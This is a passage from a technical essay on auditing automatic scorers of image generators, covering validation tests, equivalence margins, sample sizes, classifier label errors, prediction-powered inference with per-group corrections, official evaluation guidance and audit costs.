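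The claim also needs a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, such as two percentage points of people's votes. The auditor should write all of this down before seeing any scores. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library for evaluating image generators, reports that the ranking of generators on prompt match can change with the metric and is not always the same across datasets. A developer who chose the metric and prompts after seeing the scores could pick a combination that favours its own generator.

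### Eight tests

These tests suit a claim about comparing generators.

| Test | Quantity measured | Data needed | Result that counts against reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, by type of prompt and generator | The scorer's win rate for each pair of generators, minus people's | Blind human choices on pictures from the generators being compared | An error beyond the margin that favours one generator |
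| Repeated checks on frozen pairs | Scores and pair accuracy over time | A fixed set of judged pairs, plus new pairs from each new generator | Changed scores for unchanged pictures, or lower accuracy on new generators |
| Defect pairs | How often the clean picture scores higher | Pictures with and without one added fault | Many ties or wrong choices, especially for faults that one generator often makes |
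| Irrelevant changes | Shift in the average score | Copies with altered brightness, size, compression or borders | A shift large enough to reverse a lead that matters |
| Group gaps at equal quality | Difference in average score between groups | Pictures of different people for the same prompts, with several quality ratings each | Failure to rule out a gap beyond the margin |
| Prompt wording | Change in the lead, or in a group gap, when the wording changes | Several paraphrases of each prompt, and opposite trait words | A new ranking after a paraphrase, or a group gap that reverses with the trait |
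| Selection and optimisation | People's preference for the optimised pictures as the score rises | Blind comparisons at several values of N and several stages of training | Preference that stalls or falls while the score keeps rising |
| Raters and instructions | Match between the scorer's training data and the claim | Who the raters were, what instructions they had, and which generators have trained on the scorer | Missing records, or raters who judged something else |

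Overall accuracy is a poor summary of the first test. People judged that 93.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures matched their GenEval prompts, so a scorer that passed every picture would be 93.1% accurate on them. Its Youden's J would be zero. That statistic is the share of good pictures that pass plus the share of bad pictures that fail, minus one, or 1 + 0 − 1 here. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed which agreement statistics are reported in 24 recent papers on automatic judges and evaluators. For comparing generators, the most useful figures are the scorer's two error rates, the share of good pictures it fails and the share of bad pictures it passes, calculated separately for each generator.

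An audit should also show how much human raters disagree with each other. Kamath and colleagues report that GenEval's initial agreement with people was 83% overall and 91% on pictures where the raters were unanimous, so part of its apparent error came from pictures that people also disagreed about.

The frozen pairs can reveal three changes. If a commercial judge gives the same picture a new score, the judge may have changed, since companies often update their models without notice. If new raters judge the old pictures more harshly, people's standards have changed. If the judge's scores and people's standards are both stable but agreement is lower on pictures from new generators, the scorer has drifted as GenEval did.

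To make defect pairs, an auditor can add a single fault, such as a sixth finger, to a clean picture so that composition and colour stay the same. To test irrelevant changes, the auditor should alter only one side of a comparison, as Hwang and colleagues did. People, rather than a second scorer, should judge the optimisation test.

### Showing that a gap is small

Researchers usually test whether a gap between groups differs from zero. They may conclude from a nonsignificant result that the scorer is fair, even though small studies often miss real gaps. Suppose 100 pictures from each of two groups show a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. The standard error is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, so p is about 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.43, which includes gaps large enough to matter greatly when someone selects the top 1% of pictures.

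An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the gap is negligible. The auditor sets a margin d in advance and accepts the scorer only if the data rule out a gap larger than d in either direction. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −d and d. In the example, that interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38, so the scorer fails at a margin of 0.1.

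In a large dataset, by contrast, a negligible gap can be statistically significant. Across all of SocialCounterfactuals, a gap of 0.013 between men and women would be just significant, but its 90% interval would be 0.002 to 0.024, which falls within a margin of 0.1, so the gap would count as negligible.

The margin for the gap should depend on how the score will be used. In a benchmark, the distortion equals the gap times the difference between the two generators' shares of pictures showing the favoured group. If those shares could differ by 40 percentage points and the developer wants to report leads as small as 0.04 standard deviations, the gap must stay below 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 standard deviations. In filtering, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would split the top 1% of pictures about 57 to 43 between two equally large groups, which a developer may find too uneven.

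Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey fairness research on image generators in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and find that studies often name an ideal without stating how much deviation from it is acceptable. They think this is fine for exploratory work, but that anyone who claims a system is fair should set the criterion in advance and allow for sampling and labelling errors. One study they cite found that only 8 of 43 occupations were within 5% of American workforce figures. More occupations would have passed with a wider band, so researchers have to justify the band before they see the results. The survey covers the output of generators, but the argument applies equally to scorers.

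### How many pictures the tests need

To detect a gap of d standard deviations between two independent groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

pictures. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, z₂ is 0.84. With d = 0.1, n is 1,570. An equivalence test uses a similar formula with different constants:

| Goal, with an 80% chance of success | Pictures per group |
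|---|---|
| Detect a true gap of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Show that a gap is within 0.1 when it is really 0 | 1,713 |
| Show that a gap is within 0.1 when it is really 0.05 | 4,947 |

SocialCounterfactuals has roughly 183 pictures of each gender per occupation. With that many, a test that treats the pictures as independent will detect a gap of 0.1 only about 16% of the time. Matching helps a good deal, since about 314 pairs are enough to detect the same gap if the scores of two matched pictures have a correlation of 0.8.

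An audit that compares many groups on many prompts needs to correct for false alarms. Six groups form 15 pairs, so 60 prompts give 900 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 900, which raises the requirement from 1,570 pictures per group to about 4,750. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

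An auditor can claim that every gap is within the margin only if every equivalence test passes. Extra tests therefore make a false claim less likely and need no correction for multiple comparisons, but they also make a fair scorer more likely to fail. With 30 independent tests that each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,740 pictures per group for each test.

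An audit needs enough prompts as well as enough pictures per prompt. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 20 prompts has a standard error of at least 0.2 / √20 = 0.045, however many pictures it scores. A mixed model can account for this variation by estimating it along with the average gap. In its report AI 800-3, the American standards agency NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

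### Errors in the ratings of quality

The group test compares pictures that people consider equally good, which requires a quality rating for every picture. Errors in those ratings can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a scorer treats two groups identically, and its score rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of true quality. The generator draws one group worse, by 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, which means that 30% of their variation within each group is noise, adjusting for them removes only 70% of the effect of the real difference. The rest appears as a gap of

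0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.054

against the badly drawn group, more than half of a 0.1 margin. Averaging three independent ratings per picture raises the reliability to 0.875 and reduces the false gap to about 0.02.

Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. If they rate pictures of one group higher because they find the faces more attractive, pictures with equal ratings are not equally good, and a scorer with the same bias will pass the audit. As a check, the auditor can include pictures whose relative quality does not depend on opinion, such as the same photograph with and without an added fault.

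### The auditor's own instruments

Auditors often use classifiers to label race, attractiveness or nudity, because labelling thousands of pictures by hand is slow. These classifiers need validation too, because their errors can overstate an audit's findings as well as understate them.

Random errors in group labels make gaps between groups look smaller. With two equally large groups and a classifier that is right 85% of the time for both, 15% of the pictures under each label belong to the other group. A true gap of 0.13 then appears as 0.13 × (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.09, which is within an equivalence margin of 0.1. Such errors make a real gap harder to detect in an ordinary significance test, but in an equivalence test they raise the chance of wrongly concluding that the gap is within the margin.

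Unequal errors can exaggerate a difference. Suppose a nudity classifier flags 30% of the pictures of women and 18% of the pictures of men. From pictures that people have checked, the auditor knows its sensitivity (the share of nude pictures it flags) and its specificity (the share of other pictures it leaves alone). A formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate:

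true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of pictures of women and 18% of pictures of men. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.80 for women, the true rate for women is 0.10 / 0.75 = 13%. If both are 0.90 for men, the true rate for men is 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. The true difference is then about 3 percentage points, not 12. Using the men's error rates for both groups would put the women's rate at 25% and increase the difference to 15 points, so correcting with another group's error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. For the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, separate error rates for men and women would show how much of the large rise in flagged pictures of women came from the classifier.

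An instrument should also be independent of the scorer. Suppose a scorer rewards brighter pictures, and a race classifier built on the same network tends to label brighter faces as White. Pictures labelled White will then score higher even if the scorer ignores race. A second classifier with a different design helps, but a random sample labelled by people is better because it provides error rates for each group. Attractiveness predictors need the most care because they learned the tastes of people who may differ from the population the claim is about.

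Labelling race also raises ethical problems. A generated person has no identity to report, so the label can only describe how viewers perceive the picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge this and add that discrete categories simplify complex identities. Viewers in different countries may also sort the same faces differently. With photographs of real people, a label can contradict how the person identifies, and others may reuse it for purposes the person never agreed to.

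Refusing to use labels would also do harm, because nobody could measure whether a scorer favours White faces. A reasonable compromise is to limit how the labels are used. Auditors can describe them as perceived race, let raters answer "can't tell", and report how often raters disagreed. For real people, auditors can use self-reported identities given with consent, and should not release the individual labels or a classifier trained on them.

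### Correcting a score with human labels

A scorer with a known error can still be useful. Suppose it estimates the probability that a picture matches its prompt, and its scores average 0.70 over 10,000 pictures from one generator. People then label a separate random sample of 500 pictures from the same generator and the same kinds of prompts, giving each a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. On those 500, the scores average 0.06 higher than the labels, so the corrected estimate of the match rate is 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

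Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the scorer works. For an average, with N scored pictures and n labelled ones:

estimate = average of s over the N pictures + average of (y − s) over the n pictures

standard error = √[Var(s) / N + Var(y − s) / n]

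Here s is the score and y is the human label. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the scores and 0.40 for the differences y − s, the standard error is √(0.0625 / 10,000 + 0.16 / 500) = 0.018, and the 95% interval is 0.605 to 0.675. Without the correction, the standard error would be 0.0025 and the interval would be 0.695 to 0.705, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels, so scoring a million more pictures would hardly reduce it. The labels alone would give a standard error of 0.021. Using the scores as well reduces the error about as much as 200 extra labels would, a useful but modest gain.

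*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. The later version in *PPI++* (2023), which matches another survey method, multiplies the scores by a weight λ. The best λ is roughly the covariance of scores and labels divided by the variance of the scores. In the example it is about 1.06, close to the original formula's weight of 1, so the adjustment changes almost nothing. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the best λ would be 0, and the method would use the labels alone. Keeping λ at 1 would then raise the standard error to 0.024, which is higher than with the labels alone.

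The correction is valid only if the labelled pictures represent the scored ones. In the earlier best-of-100 example, labels on ordinary pictures would suggest that no correction is needed, even though the winning pictures' scores are inflated. After any selection or training on the score, people have to label the resulting pictures.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the scores must not depend on the labelled sample, so an auditor cannot adjust a judge's prompt until it fits the 500 labels and then use the same labels for the correction. The method estimates the raters' judgement, so if they favour attractive faces, even an accurate estimate will include that bias.

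The method can also correct a win rate based on PickScore or HPSv3, even though their scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the sigmoid of the difference between two generators' scores is the predicted vote, and a person's choice is the label.

Scores can also guide which pictures people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three collections of human preferences between texts and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted the items into ten bins by score, had people label the same share of each bin, and averaged the labels, weighting each bin by its size. In their main tests, adding the best fixed correction to binning reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27%. The two methods overlap because both remove the variation that the score can predict. Binning is simpler and a sensible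 default, although the evidence comes from text.

More elaborate designs carry risks. Liu and colleagues also used a first round of labels to decide where to collect the rest. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems compared with allocating labels by score alone, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. It helped in only one of eight settings for the preference data. They found that estimating each system's average more accurately did not always help identify the best system.

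### How one correction can hide two errors

The estimate of 0.64 can be right overall and wrong for every group in it. Suppose half the pictures show people from group A and half from group B, and people find that both groups' pictures match their prompts equally often:

| | Group A | Group B | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| People's labels | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
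| After one correction of −0.06 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| After a separate correction for each group | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scorer is 0.12 too high for group A and correct for group B. A single correction shifts both groups' scores by the same amount, so the false 0.12 gap between them remains. Mozer proves that the remaining bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, and that more labels do not reduce it. The remedy is a separate correction for each group.

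Correcting each group separately takes more labels. With 250 labels per group and the same standard deviations as before, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.036, so the 95% interval is about ±0.07. Narrowing it to ±0.03 would take about 1,500 labels per group.

The same problem arises when comparing generators. GenEval gave Bagel 78.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave them 87.7% and 93.1%. Adding the average error of 13.3 points to both GenEval scores gives 92.1% and 88.7%, so Bagel still leads by 3.4 points, although people put Gemini ahead by 5.4. An audit that measured the error on one generator's pictures and applied the same correction to another's would have the same problem.

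Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real data. Two judges marked answers by the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark. In biology, one judge had a Youden's J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which means it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and 0.38 on Qwen's. When error rates measured on one model were used to correct the scores of both, the comparison in biology confidently favoured the weaker model. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so a given mismatch in error rates causes more bias when the judge is weak.

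Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before relying on a shared correction. The confidence interval for that difference must include zero, but this isn't sufficient to justify sharing a correction, just as a non-significant gap does not show fairness. If checking whether sharing is safe requires labelled outputs from every generator, much of the expected saving disappears.

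### What official guidance asks for

*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an official standard for automatic judges. The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this "one of the most important procedural differences" from human grading. For language models used as judges, it suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference. It also recommends a power analysis to choose the number of test items.

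The Network's advice on splitting data would help meet the independence condition above. As a starting point, evaluators should explore with two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result. They should also record the model version and keep the judge's logs. These records would help explain why the score on a frozen pair changed.

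The guidance leaves the hardest decisions to the evaluator. It covers language models but not image generators, and it excludes the interpretation of results. It sets no minimum level of agreement with people and contains no recommendation for equivalence margins or equal accuracy across groups. The Network also leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should do first.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and concerns language models, as does the Network's document, which builds on it and is also voluntary. The NIST guide also covers AI agents. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October. It offers a four-stage method for designing custom assessments and explicitly includes multimodal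 models. An auditor of image scorers could use its structure but would still have to choose the tests.

### Whether the audit is worth its cost

The UK AI Security Institute calls human grading expensive and time-consuming, which is the usual argument for automatic judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judges for text, lists their cost-effectiveness among the assumptions researchers should question. Whether a judge is cost-effective depends largely on how often someone will use it after the audit.

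A company that just wants to choose between two generators has little reason to audit a scorer first, because asking people directly usually takes fewer human judgments. About 780 blind votes give an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one generator to another by 55 to 45. An equivalence test for two groups, which is only one of the eight tests in the audit, takes about 10,300 ratings (three quality ratings for each of 1,713 pictures per group).

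An audit can be worth its cost when the scorer will be used repeatedly. In the worked example, estimating one generator's match rate with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,300 labels without the scorer and 1,700 with it. If each label costs as much as a rating, saving 600 labels per estimate would cover the cost of a 10,300-rating audit after about 17 such estimates.

A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed. For a yes-or-no judge, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of y − s as the rate of disagreement with people minus the square of the average error. With the same average error of 0.06, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pictures would reduce the requirement to about 1,200 labels. At 20% disagreement, the simple correction would need about 2,500, more than using no judge, though tuning λ would lower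 that to about 1,700. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that combining a judge with human labels can be more precise than human evaluation alone when the judge is accurate enough.

At ten seconds each, the GenEval audit's 23,226 annotations would take about 65 hours, a manageable amount of work for a company that trains image generators. But those annotations also ranked all eight generators directly, so nobody needed GenEval's scores for them. The scores would have been useful for the next generators, but those are the ones on which GenEval's agreement with people was getting worse.
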